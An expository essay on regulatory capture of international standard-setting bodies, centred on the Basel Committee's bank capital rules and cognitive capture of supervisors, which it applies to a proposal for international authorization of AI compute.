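# Capture of international technical and regulatory bodies by powerful firms and states, and what it implies for control of AI compute

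## What capture means, and the proposal to authorize AI compute

Much of the world's technical regulation begins in international bodies that are little known outside their fields. Their committees decide how much capital a large bank should hold, how much pesticide residue may remain on fruit, and how a phone connects to a network. Many are standard-setting bodies, which write technical rules that others adopt in products or law. Much of what they write is soft law, which is not binding by itself, but firms and governments follow it because markets, lenders or national laws refer to it.

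The firms and states subject to these rules also help write them. This is useful, because a committee that knew nothing about banking would write bad banking rules. But those firms and states may end up steering the regulator for their own benefit, which economists and political scientists call regulatory capture.

The problem now matters for AI policy too. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, sketched a scheme in *d/acc* (2025) under which large AI chips would stop working unless international bodies renewed their permission every week. We can start guessing how such bodies would behave from how existing ones have behaved, but that requires a stricter definition of "capture" than usual.

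### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The best-known version of the idea comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler held that an industry, as a rule, acquires the regulation it lives under, and that this regulation serves mainly the industry's benefit. (The phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out.)

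Stigler's argument starts from the state's power to coerce, which no firm has. An industry can want four things from that power: cash, barriers against new competitors, curbs on rival products, and help with fixing prices. Cash is often not the best of these, because newcomers will enter the industry and claim a share. Stigler's example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices. Half that amount in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry, but existing refiners would have had to split it with every new refiner. So Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry.

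Stigler also tested this idea on state weight limits for trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Every American state had such limits by the early 1930s. If the limits followed economic interests, they should have been looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances (and so had less to fear from trucks), and where good roads could bear the load. The data fitted these predictions, and the three factors together accounted for about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

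That is decent evidence that interests and rules correspond, but much weaker evidence that the railroads got the rules written. It is not enough to support the claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". A fiftieth-anniversary reassessment in the online magazine ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses.

The most careful repair job is that of Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a volume by two Harvard scholars and their contributors. On their definition, capture happens when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone alleging capture then has three things to supply:

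1. An account of the public interest, stated clearly enough that someone could show it to be wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that public interest and toward the industry's.
3. Action by the industry, taken with intent, and effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Most allegations fail on the last of these. Carpenter and Moss give an example. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad commission. Olney wrote that the commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while increasingly taking the railroads' view. The letter shows only that one interested lawyer expected the commission to be captured, though scholars have quoted it for decades as proof that it was.

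The standard of proof is high, and Carpenter and Moss concede that it may cause scholars to miss real cases. They think the closest American fit is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which let no new trunk airline into the market between 1938 and Stigler's article, but even there they call the proof of industry action elusive. Proof is presumably even harder to find for international bodies, where much of the bargaining happens in private. It makes sense to reserve "capture" for cases with evidence on all three counts and to say "influence" where some of it is missing.

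Under weak capture, special interests make regulation less useful, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced. A weakly captured AI regulator could therefore still be worth having. Capture can also favor firms in different ways. Stigler worried about rules that protect established firms from competitors. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. A leading AI company could plausibly want either kind, depending on whether it feared its competitors or its regulator more.

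Neither kind of capture requires a bribe or a threat. Regulators may come to see a problem the way the industry does. Carpenter and Moss call this cultural capture and apply the same three tests to it. Others call it cognitive capture.

### Influence, expertise and honest error

Suppose an international committee sets the highest temperature a laptop battery may reach. The battery makers ask it to delay a new limit by a year because the testing laboratories are fully booked. Consumer groups object, and the committee publishes both arguments and grants a delay of four months. This is ordinary influence, because the makers changed the rule openly and against opposition, and nobody has shown that the change harmed the public.

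Next, an engineer from one of the makers shows that the committee's draft test measures heat at the wrong end of the battery. The committee repeats the measurement, agrees, and fixes the test, which now catches more of the dangerous batteries, including some made by the engineer's own employer. The engineer contributed useful expertise, and a rule barring industry engineers from taking part would have left the public with a worse test.

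In the last case, the committee sets a limit using the best published data, but the data turn out to be wrong and batteries catch fire. This is an honest error because, although the makers saved money in the meantime, none of them had asked for that limit or hidden anything. Another ProMarket article makes the general point that inefficient rules do not by themselves amount to capture.

It would be capture if the makers knew about the fires, kept the data to themselves, lobbied at meeting after meeting for a higher limit, and got it.

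Real cases are less clear-cut, particularly where expertise is involved. *Regulatory capture and quality* (2017) models an interest group that can spend resources to produce information for an official. The group makes more effort if it has some hope of winning the official over, so making the official immune to capture is not generally the best policy. In the model, it is better to choose an official who starts out more opposed to the group than the government is but can be persuaded by good information. This result is theoretical, illustrated with two rulemakings at the US securities regulator, and does not show how often the approach works in practice. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that excluding industry has no drawbacks.

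Accusations of capture are also poor evidence of it. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of rulemaking at the US Food and Drug Administration, showed that interest groups tend to call a rulemaking captured when they don't get their way.

### Firms and states as captors

Carpenter and Moss write about industries, but they note that "interest" could replace "industry" in their definition, and they mention labor unions. For international bodies, the definition must be extended further to include states. Great-power capture means that one or a few powerful states steer a body's decisions toward their own interest and away from its mandate.

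Capture of an international body has to be judged against the body's mandate, rather than against the public interest as in the domestic case. A food company has no official role in deciding how safe food should be, but states are members of many international bodies and send delegates to defend national interests. Hard bargaining by a state is therefore not a sign of capture. A body starts to look captured when its mandate is to judge all countries by the same criteria but it treats powerful ones more leniently because they are powerful.

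Firms and states also use different means of capture. Firms mostly rely on their knowledge, staff time and ability to invest elsewhere. States have votes and budget contributions, and they can walk out or exempt themselves from rules. Buterin expects that any AI safety rule a government passes will by default exempt its own military and the companies close to it. Firms and states can also work together, when a firm persuades its home government to argue for the firm's position in a body where only governments vote.

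### How researchers look for capture

The easiest way to measure influence is to count the people each company or country sends, the proposals it files, and the meetings it chairs. These counts show who had the opportunity to shape a decision, but not who did. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, warns that groups sometimes lobby loudly just to impress their own members, and that silence can be a sign of strength. European officials drafting farm policy, for instance, are likely to anticipate what the farm lobbies would do and adjust beforehand. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) surveys interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic and finds that larger organizations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. These are the leaders' own perceptions, but counting participants would not reveal this pattern.

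A second method compares what each party asked for with what it got. Researchers call this preference attainment. One version, which Dür describes, scores a group's influence as

influence = |g − s| − |g − f|

where g is the position the group wants, s the position at the start and f the position at the end. Say the battery makers want a limit of 90 degrees, the first draft has 60, and the final rule has 75. Their score is 30 − 15 = 15, because the rule moved 15 degrees their way.

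This method can detect the effects of secret lobbying because it looks at results, and a researcher can score many decisions and look for a pattern. An American project that covered 98 issues found, according to Dür, that money was a weak predictor of success and that business was only slightly more successful than other groups. That is a reason not to take capture for granted. But a score of 15 is equally consistent with the makers having done nothing while new laboratory evidence persuaded the committee. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) criticizes generations of research on these grounds, since a match between rules and industry wishes may reflect representation, or interests that happen to coincide. The scores can also understate a group's power, because a group that wins one decision in five looks weak even if that was the only decision it cared about.

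Ideally, one would compare the actual outcome with what would have happened without the group's efforts. This counterfactual comparison is the third method. Suppose the fire services had been pushing for a limit of 50 degrees and would have got it if the makers hadn't lobbied, but the final rule stays at 60. The formula above gives the makers a score of zero, even though they moved the outcome by ten degrees. Something like this may have happened in a study of the 1992 climate convention that Dür discusses. The study credited the United States with much less influence than the European Union or Japan, and only slightly more than the oil exporters. Dür suggests that the method rewarded closeness to the final text, and so penalized a country with an extreme position, however much it had changed the text.

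Researchers can't observe a counterfactual, so they have to construct it, usually by process-tracing, which means following drafts, letters and interviews step by step from a group's request to the decision. Done well, this is the only one of the three methods that provides direct evidence of intent and action. But it is slow, covers few cases, and relies on lobbyists who may exaggerate their influence and officials who deny it. When the lobbying took place in private, researchers can mistake a gap in the record for proof that nothing happened.

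Dür expects process-tracing to understate influence and preference attainment to overstate it. He recommends using them together, but admits that there is no obvious rule for what to do when their results conflict. No method provides the account of the public interest that Carpenter and Moss require, so someone has to argue for that separately.

### Buterin's proposal

Buterin's essay mainly defends "d/acc", the view that people should speed up technologies that help with defense and spread power. Critics from the AI safety community had replied that superintelligent AI might be only a few years away, so somebody would also have to slow down the dangerous technologies. Buterin answers with two strategies.

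The first is liability, under which the users of an AI system would pay for the damage it causes, and perhaps so would the companies that develop it or offer it as a service. The second is hardware controls, which Buterin would turn to only if convinced that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability rules. The aim would be the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment, to buy time to prepare. Compute here means processing power, mainly the specialized chips in data centers that train and run AI models.

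Under the proposal, manufacturers would build a trusted security chip into all industrial-scale AI hardware, but not into consumer devices. Once a week, the chip would check for three digital signatures, which are short codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. Each signature would come from a major international body, and at least one of the bodies must have no military affiliation. The hardware would run for another week if all three signatures arrived, and stop otherwise.

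The same three signatures work for every covered machine in the world, so there is no practical way to keep one running without keeping them all running. The hardware could also require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, which would make it hard to give them secretly to a favored customer.

Buterin sees several advantages. The system would do developers little harm until someone used it. People would resist extending it to their laptops because having to go online every week is a nuisance. Most importantly, it would be hard to exempt anyone, including armies, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. Export controls, by contrast, rest on trusting one's own side and not the other. Buterin calls both strategies stopgaps, since whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

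The design is a clever but uneven defense against capture. It prevents the most familiar kind of favor, because a captured body could not sell permission to one company or exempt one country's machines. It also gives every operator of covered hardware the same interest in getting the signatures. But requiring all three signatures protects much better against wrongful approval than against wrongful refusal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outside pressure has a one in ten chance of corrupting each body's decision, independently of the others. The chance that all three sign when they should refuse is then one in a thousand, while the chance that at least one refuses when all should sign is 27 percent. Independence is a generous assumption, since a state strong enough to pressure one body can probably pressure all three.

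Proposals to act on chips have continued. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to AI data centers, Buterin replied that the ability to cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent would be the better approach, according to *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (Basu, 2026). *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), an opinion piece by University of Montreal researcher David Krueger, also argues that stopping AI means targeting the chips. Buterin still distrusts concentrated control. His *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) attacks the plan to let well-meaning companies build dangerous AI first and make it safe afterwards. *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists oversight across borders among the alternatives.

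### Five jobs for a compute authority

The 2025 essay names no international bodies and gives no procedure for choosing them. Here, compute authorization means any arrangement in which large AI chips keep running only while they receive valid permission from outside, and a compute authority means the organization or organizations that grant or withhold that permission. A compute authority would have five jobs, and each would give anyone trying to capture it a different opportunity.

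1. Write the chip specification. Engineers must define how the security chip checks signatures, how it resists tampering and what exactly happens when permission lapses. The firms that would build the chips know most about this, and a small weakness in the text could undo everything else.

2. Decide which hardware is covered. "Industrial-scale" has to become a number, and the number has to keep up with technology. Buterin gives a warning from a Californian bill that applied to AI models costing over $100 million to train: soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a state-of-the-art model for $6 million. Every revision of the threshold would be worth a great deal to whoever sat just above it.

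3. Judge the danger. Someone has to decide whether warning signs justify stopping the machines, probably in a hurry and with much of the evidence in the hands of the companies under suspicion. Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, reports that experts considering an emergency stop are asking who would decide when to use it.

4. Issue or withhold permission. This is the weekly signing itself. The keyholders could be the same people who judge the danger, or they could act on someone else's advice. Signing would quickly become routine, while a refusal would stop harmless work along with the dangerous kind, so nearly all the everyday pressure would favor signing.

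5. Verify compliance. Buterin suggests random inspection. Inspectors would need to get into chip factories and data centers, some of them military, in countries that may not want them there, and they would need to know about the buildings that nobody had declared.

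## The Basel Committee: large banks and the rules on bank capital

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the rules on how much capital an international bank needs. The central bank governors of the G10, a group of rich countries, set it up in 1974, after bank failures in Germany and New York showed that banking trouble could cross borders. It meets at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, Switzerland.

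The Basel Committee has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz (2023) in *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance*. All are central banks or banking supervisors, so neither ministers nor bankers have a seat. The membership was much narrower, with no developing countries, during the talks on Basel II, the accord at the center of most accusations of capture. The public could not attend meetings or find out who had been there and what they had discussed, according to Lall (2009) in *Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed*.

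Under the committee's charter, its decisions have no legal force. The members agree on a text by consensus, and the authorities in each country then write it into their own rules. In the United States, three banking agencies publish a draft, collect comments and vote on a final version. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, puts the standards into its rulebook. Many countries without a seat on the committee also adopt the standards, partly because the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use them to judge whether a country's banks are sound.

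### How a bank's own estimates cut its capital

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that it does not have to pay back, mainly shareholders' money and profits it has kept. The bank can lend this money out like the rest of its funding, instead of holding it as cash. When borrowers default, the losses reduce capital first, and a bank with no capital left is insolvent.

The committee's first accord, Basel I (1988), used this formula:

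capital required = amount lent × risk weight × 8%

Ordinary loans to companies had a risk weight of 100 percent, and government bonds zero. A bank that lent 100 to a company therefore needed 100 × 100% × 8% = 8 of capital and could borrow the other 92.

Basel II (2004) let large banks use their own models to estimate how likely a borrower was to default within a year and how much the bank would lose if that happened. A formula in the accord turned these estimates into a risk weight. For example, a bank might lend a company 100 for two and a half years and expect to lose 45 percent in a default. If it puts the chance of default at 1 percent, the risk weight is about 92 percent and the bank needs 7.4 of capital. If it puts the same borrower's chance of default at 0.25 percent, the weight is about 49 percent and the bank needs only 4.

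Shareholders gain a lot from the lower estimate. Suppose a loan earns 1 a year after costs. That is a return of 12.5 percent on capital of 8, and 25 percent on capital of 4. But if it is the bank's only loan and it loses 5, the bank survives with capital of 8 and fails with capital of 4.

### How the models got into Basel II

Supervisors knew that Basel I had faults. It required as much capital for a loan to a blue-chip company as for a customer's overdraft. Banks responded by choosing the riskier borrowers within each category, who paid more interest. They also packaged loans into securities to get them off their books, often while keeping much of the risk. By the late 1990s capital levels were falling again. The committee therefore had its own reasons to want finer risk weights, regardless of what the banks argued.

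The banks had already won one argument about models by then. In 1993 the committee had proposed a standard method for calculating the capital banks needed against trading losses. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington association of large American and European banks, objected that the method ignored the more sophisticated models its members already used. In April 1995 the committee gave way and accepted "value-at-risk" models, which estimate the loss a portfolio should rarely exceed.

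In November 1997 the IIF began asking for similar treatment for loans. Lall traces what followed through committee papers, press releases and interviews. Regulators were doubtful at first. At a conference in September 1998, Bank of England staff spoke of "significant hurdles", and two Federal Reserve economists found that the rating systems of large American banks were less advanced than most people assumed. The committee's first draft, in June 1999, gave internal ratings only a few paragraphs, as an option for some sophisticated banks. Its main proposal was to tie risk weights to credit rating agencies' grades.

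That same month the IIF set up a steering committee to make recommendations on the new accord, and in 2000 it published a report urging the Basel Committee to let banks use their own ratings. By mid-2000 the Basel Committee's working group on credit risk had begun informal work with the IIF on how to do this. The second draft, in January 2001, set out a complete internal ratings approach, which the final accord of 2004 changed very little.

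Small banks and developing countries mostly realized this when they read the second draft. An officer of an American association of community banks told Lall that by the time the association got involved, the large banks had already convinced the committee. In 2002 five large emerging economies complained at a closed meeting in Cape Town that the accord would put their banks at a disadvantage. The committee's chairman, William McDonough, accused them of trying to "derail the whole process".

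Large banks won other provisions. In 2001 the committee dropped a planned charge for the risks of credit derivatives after the derivatives industry's association lobbied against it. The 1999 draft set a risk weight of 20 percent for the safest grade of securities made from packaged loans. After several rounds of objections from the securitization industry, the committee lowered the weight to 7 percent for banks using the advanced approach. This reduced the capital those banks had to hold against every $100 of such securities from $1.60 to $0.56.

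Impact studies show fairly clearly that banks using the most advanced models stood to gain. One from 2006 forecast that these banks would need between 7.1 and 26.7 percent less capital than under Basel I, while banks on the standard weights would need 1.7 percent more. This combines two kinds of capture, since the rules became weaker for the largest banks and also protected them from small competitors, which couldn't afford the models.

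### Did the banks capture the committee?

Lall concludes that large banks did capture the committee, and the case is stronger than most allegations of capture. Carpenter and Moss's first requirement for showing capture is a testable account of the public interest. The committee supplied one in 1999, when it said that the new accord should at least maintain the overall level of capital in the banking system and continue to enhance fair competition between banks. The forecasts were that the accord would instead lower capital and make competition less fair, and by 2004 the text no longer included either objective.

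It is unclear whether lobbying caused the change. The dates fit, and the IIF could list seven areas in which the 2001 draft had followed its recommendations. But lobbyists like to take credit, and the committee could have come to favor internal ratings because it wanted to fix Basel I. Supervisors also found the models persuasive in themselves, partly because supervisors depended on the banks to learn about them. Lall's four main examples are all provisions where the industry got its way, which makes its success rate look higher than it was.

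The capital rules for trading provide better evidence. A former member of the committee told Lall that "we went too far on capital relief for the trading book", and that the industry had convinced the regulators. Researchers rarely get such an admission from someone who was lobbied.

The committee also had reason to doubt value-at-risk models. On five days in one quarter around the time of Russia's 1998 debt default, the American bank Bankers Trust lost more from trading than its model predicted it would lose on only one day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so with an accurate model there would usually have been one such day or none. Lall writes that nobody on the committee questioned the models in 1999, but the committee disclosed so little about its discussions that it is hard to see how an outsider could be sure.

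Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, studied the Basel II talks through archives and interviews with participants. Young agrees that private lobbyists had unprecedented access, but found that this access did not always give them influence, and that when it did, the result was sometimes a stricter rule. Young therefore objects to treating capture as all or nothing.

Young and Lall could both be right about the facts, since a lobby can lose many arguments and still win the one that matters most to it. But if Young's evidence is sound, critics of international bodies are wrong to infer, as they often do, that banks wrote the rules because they took part in the discussions.

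The political scientist Goldbach counted the wins and losses of nine national, international and transnational actors in the Basel II talks. An actor won when the final accord included something it had supported, and lost when the accord left out something it wanted or included something it opposed. Large transnational banks won on 17 proposals and lost on 26, a success rate of about 40 percent. American regulators won 18 and lost 18. The Basel Committee, which Goldbach also counted as an actor, won 28 and lost 17.

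These numbers suggest that the committee did not simply do what large banks told it to. They are much weaker evidence of who gained more overall, because the decision to let banks use their own models counts no more than a minor definition. Like other preference attainment scores, they also can't show why an actor got what it wanted.

Goldbach's explanation is that two kinds of coalition work at once. In one, politicians ally with firms from their own country to protect their competitive position. In the other, international banks ally with regulators who want harmonized rules. On this view, there is no single captor.

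A powerful state could also plausibly capture the committee. After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, Congress pushed for tougher capital rules, American banks protested that their Japanese rivals faced looser ones, and American regulators used the committee to get a common standard, Basel I. The United States was pursuing its own interest, but this was not great-power capture, because making undercapitalized banks hold more capital was squarely within the committee's mandate. For Basel II, Lall rejects Duncan Wood's theory that American power decided the outcome. Congress was attacking American regulators at the time for hurting the country's own regional banks, and the winners were large banks from many countries. Goldbach's even score for the American regulators also counts against Wood's theory.

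The evidence supports the charge that large international banks used early and privileged access to press for internal models and lighter treatment of trading and securitization, and that they got rules that broke the committee's own promise about capital levels. The trading provisions come closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Internal ratings are probably a case of capture, though there is some doubt about how far the committee would have gone without the banks' pressure. The evidence does not show that banks controlled the accord as a whole.

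Lall argues that Basel II partly caused the financial crisis, but the evidence doesn't show this. Europe began to apply the accord only in 2007, and the United States had not started when Lall was writing in 2009. Lall replies that banks adjusted in advance, and points out that asset-backed securities grew from 7 percent of American GDP in March 2004 to 18 percent in June 2007. But low interest rates and booming house prices could also explain that growth, so its timing is weak evidence that Basel II was responsible.

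The British mortgage lender Northern Rock switched to the advanced approach in June 2007, and its risk-weighted assets almost halved. Its chief executive said this had left surplus capital, which the bank could pay out as a higher dividend. When the bank collapsed soon afterwards, its capital was about 2 percent of its total assets. The switch came too late to explain the bank's reckless growth in the preceding years, but it shows how much a model could reduce a capital requirement just when the bank needed the capital.

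The nearest equivalent to internal ratings in AI would be for a compute authority to rely on AI companies' own tests when deciding whether the machines were safe to run. The companies might well have the best tests available, but they would also have a strong reason to favor tests they could pass.

### Basel III and the limit on models

Lall was too pessimistic when he wrote in his title that any Basel III would also be doomed. From 2010 the committee raised the minimum for common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, from 2 percent of risk-weighted assets to 4.5 percent, and added a buffer of 2.5 percent. It also introduced surcharges for the largest banks, rules on how much ready cash banks need, and a leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3 percent of a bank's total exposures. Northern Rock would have failed to meet this last requirement, which a bank can't reduce with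 a clever risk model because it ignores risk weights.

Banks kept on lobbying, or at least some of them did. Between 2010 and 2014, the committee's consultations drew 1,494 responses from all kinds of organizations. Only 143 individual banks wrote in, out of more than 33,000 worldwide, and they came overwhelmingly from the richest tenth of banks and the most international hundredth. (International trade associations such as the IIF sent many of the other responses.)

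Banks were more likely to write if they already faced strict capital requirements at home. Such banks have a reason to want strict rules for everyone, as American banks did before Basel I, because foreign competitors would then lose their advantage. Some of the largest banks may instead have written to weaken the rules. The counts don't show which motive was stronger, because they cover only who wrote, not what the banks asked for. They do show that small and purely domestic banks were almost absent, as Lall found for Basel II.

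In December 2017 the committee finally limited how far banks could lower their capital requirements by using their own models. Different banks' models had produced very different risk weights, and the committee called the variability worrying. Its main remedy was the "output floor". A bank may still use its own models where the rules allow, but its total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights require capital of 8 and the bank's models give 4, the bank needs 5.8. The floor reversed much, but not all, of what large banks had won in 2001.

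### Weakening the standard at home

The 2017 agreement then had to go through national rulemaking, where much of the softening has happened. Delimatsis and colleagues explain that non-binding standards help domestic interests prevail over international commitments. They add that many scholars and regulators consider poor implementation a bigger failing of the Basel system than the way the committee writes its standards.

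The United States applied only selected parts of Basel II, and only to selected banks. This fits poorly with Lall's argument that arriving first matters so much in banking because nobody has to ratify the deal at home, so latecomers get no second chance. Goldbach notes that latecomers can do well even in the international talks if they can raise the alarm at home, because the committee needs unanimity.

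A compute authority would face a similar stage when countries passed laws requiring manufacturers to fit Buterin's security chip. Each legislature could change the definition of covered hardware or postpone the start date. Once the chips were installed, the weekly signatures would leave much less room for national variation.

The United States has gone furthest in softening the 2017 agreement. In 2023 its agencies proposed a version that would have raised the capital requirements of the largest banks by 19 percent, but widespread opposition defeated it, as Roland (2026) recounts in *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*. A revised plan in 2024 would have raised them by 9 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). In March 2026 the agencies published a third version. Banking Dive reported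 that this version would raise the requirement by 1.4 percent by itself, but that the requirement would fall by 4.8 percent when combined with changes to the surcharge on the largest banks and to the annual stress tests. The three plans don't cover exactly the same rules, but each is clearly softer than the one before.

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who had led the work on the 2023 version, voted against the new one. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, counts more than 20 material departures from Basel III that lower requirements. For trading risk, the proposal drops the output floor and turns the standard method into a ceiling. If the standard method gives 8, a bank whose model gives 4 would need only 4, and a bank whose model gives 12 would need 8. Including an earlier change to the leverage rules, Barr puts the total reduction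 for the eight largest banks at 6 percent, or $60 billion. These banks hold around 60 percent of the sector's assets, according to a speech on the BIS website.

Barr is defending his own earlier plan, and the agencies see the new proposal differently. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) describes it as "generally consistent" with the committee's standards. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) says that capital in the banking system would "modestly decrease" but stay far above its level before the financial crisis. That last point is fair, so even this diluted version of Basel III would leave the public better protected than Basel II did.

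The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would eliminate the "advanced approaches" and require the largest banks to use standardized weights for their loans instead of their own models. This would abolish the main concession that the IIF won in 2001, but the proposal would still cut the largest banks' capital. The agencies had not yet adopted the final rules at the start of December 2026, when the Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

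Britain has stayed closer to the committee's text but has been slow to apply it. Most of its rules take effect on January 1, 2027, four years after the committee's deadline, and the rules on internal models for trading follow a year later. In *PS1/26* (2026), the Prudential Regulation Authority attributes the latest one-year delay to uncertainty about when other major jurisdictions would act and to concern for competitiveness and growth. It keeps the output floor and has adjusted the rules so that capital requirements for loans to small businesses and infrastructure do not rise overall.

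In 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority proposed further changes to the trading models, to bring them into line with other countries and make them easier to use. One change would give banks three years instead of one before a test of their models' accuracy could affect their capital. In November the Bank of England separately proposed cutting major British banks' capital requirements by about half a percentage point of risk-weighted assets, according to Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026).

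The European Union began applying most of its version in January 2025. It delayed the trading rules, and in 2025 it postponed them again, to January 2027, so that its banks wouldn't face them before their American and British competitors did.

Regulators in all three places have therefore been watching one another. Barr fears this will end in a "race to the bottom", because each country that drops a rule gives the others a reason to drop it too. Banks can bring this about without lobbying in Basel, by persuading their own governments that foreign rivals face looser rules, which may be true.

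This might be capture of national regulators, but it isn't capture of the Basel Committee, which has not withdrawn the output floor it agreed in 2017. Showing that national regulators were captured would require evidence that banks' lobbying produced the softer rules, rather than a change of government or sincere concern about growth. British law requires the regulator to consider competitiveness, and the regulator says openly that it did. In the United States, the opposition that sank the 2023 plan is on record, but it is harder to establish how much of it came from the banks and how much their part mattered.

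## Cognitive capture: regulators who depend on industry for knowledge

The supervisors who let banks use their own risk models had learned about those models mostly from banks, which left them open to cognitive capture.

Cognitive capture usually starts when a regulator needs information that only industry has, such as banks' records of how often small companies default on their loans. The banks provide the records, sorted into the categories they use in their own business, and the regulator hires some of their former staff to interpret them. These recruits know which figures to distrust, but they also bring the banks' idea of what counts as a normal loan, a serious risk or a naive objection. A few years later, the regulator's staff may spend most of their time asking whether one bank's model is as good as its competitors', and rarely ask what would happen if all the models were wrong in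 the same direction. Their answers may be honest and competent, but the banks have in effect chosen which questions they ask.

The economist Willem Buiter gave the best-known account of cognitive capture in August 2008, at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole. He argued that the Fed had come to care about Wall Street's comfort for its own sake, and that its officials were "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of the industry they were supposed to oversee. His main evidence included the Fed's emergency interest rate cut of 0.75 percentage points in January 2008, just after stock markets plunged.

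The economist Alan Blinder defended the Fed just as forcefully at the same session, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Deep questions from Jackson Hole* (2008). Buiter also conceded that falling share prices can be a sign of a weakening economy, so a central bank with no special sympathy for Wall Street might cut rates too. The January cut looks better in hindsight than it did to Buiter, because the American economy was already in recession.

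### Identity, status and relationships

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's volume, the legal scholar Kwak (2014) describes three ways an industry can win regulators over without persuading them on the merits.

Group identity is one source of cognitive capture. In experiments, people sorted into arbitrary groups give more money to members of their own group and trust them more. Bank supervisors and bankers have much more in common than that, since many people do both jobs during their careers. In 2010, when staff from the new American consumer protection bureau visited a large bank, an employee of the bank's regulator said "No, I'm one of you" to a bank executive who had introduced himself, thinking the employee was one of the visitors.

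People also defer to high status, even when it is irrelevant. In one experiment, researchers labeled some players "stars", supposedly for their scores on a trivia quiz but actually more or less at random, and other players offered the stars more money. By the 1990s finance had wealth, glamour and several Nobel prizes. Supervisors who couldn't follow the mathematics of value-at-risk models had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was crude and a new theory that famous economists endorsed.

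The third channel is personal relationships. It is harder to hurt the interests of someone you know. After a friendly meeting at the US Treasury in 2009, the blogger Steve Randy Waldman admitted he had been "corrupted, a little", though the meeting offered no material benefit beyond cookies. Industry has many more chances to build such relationships than consumer groups do. In early 2011 the chair of the American derivatives regulator estimated that more than 90 percent of its 475 recent meetings on new rules had been with large institutions or corporations.

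All this is plausible, but the experiments involve small stakes and mostly ordinary volunteers. They show that such biases exist, but not that they are strong enough to change a capital rule. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) fully concedes that this kind of influence is hard to prove, because regulatory decisions always have several causes and nobody collects data on whose children go to school together.

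### What a survey of supervisors found

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, tried to measure directly how much supervisors identify with the financial industry. They sent an anonymous questionnaire to the supervisory staff of the two Dutch financial regulators and analyzed 254 responses. (Both researchers worked at one of the two, the Dutch central bank.) On average, the respondents had spent 4.9 years in the financial sector before becoming supervisors.

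In the questionnaire, supervisors rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with statements such as that criticism of the financial sector felt like a personal insult. The average score was 3.2, so the typical supervisor did not identify strongly with the sector. Supervisors with more industry experience identified with it somewhat more. One extra standard deviation of experience, or about six years, was associated with a score 0.18 standard deviations higher. Supervisors who identified more with the sector performed slightly worse at their jobs, with a coefficient of −0.17.

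Multiplying the two figures gives the indirect effect of experience on performance through identification. By this route, six extra years in the industry are associated with a drop in performance of about 0.03 standard deviations, or 0.02 points on a seven-point scale.

Even this tiny effect is doubtful evidence of capture. Supervisors rated their own performance by guessing what their boss would say. The questions covered whether they completed their duties, not whether they were lenient toward banks, and in a thoroughly captured agency a lenient supervisor might get excellent ratings. The simple correlation between identification and performance was −0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The relationship emerges when the analysis compares supervisors who identify equally strongly with their own profession. That comparison is reasonable because people who identify with one group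 often identify with others, but it makes the result more fragile.

The most useful finding may be that the harmful effect of industry experience practically vanished among supervisors who felt strong ties to their profession. Supervisors' identification with the financial sector did not fade with years on the job. Veltrop and de Haan therefore doubt that "cooling-off periods", which make people wait before moving between an industry and its regulator, would help much. They recommend training and professional associations for supervisors instead.

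### Careers between regulators and banks

People often move between regulators and banks. *Financial regulators and the private sector* (Vassalos 2018), published with the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found that a third of the top officials in the European Commission's financial regulation department from 2008 to 2017 had come from the financial industry or went there afterwards.

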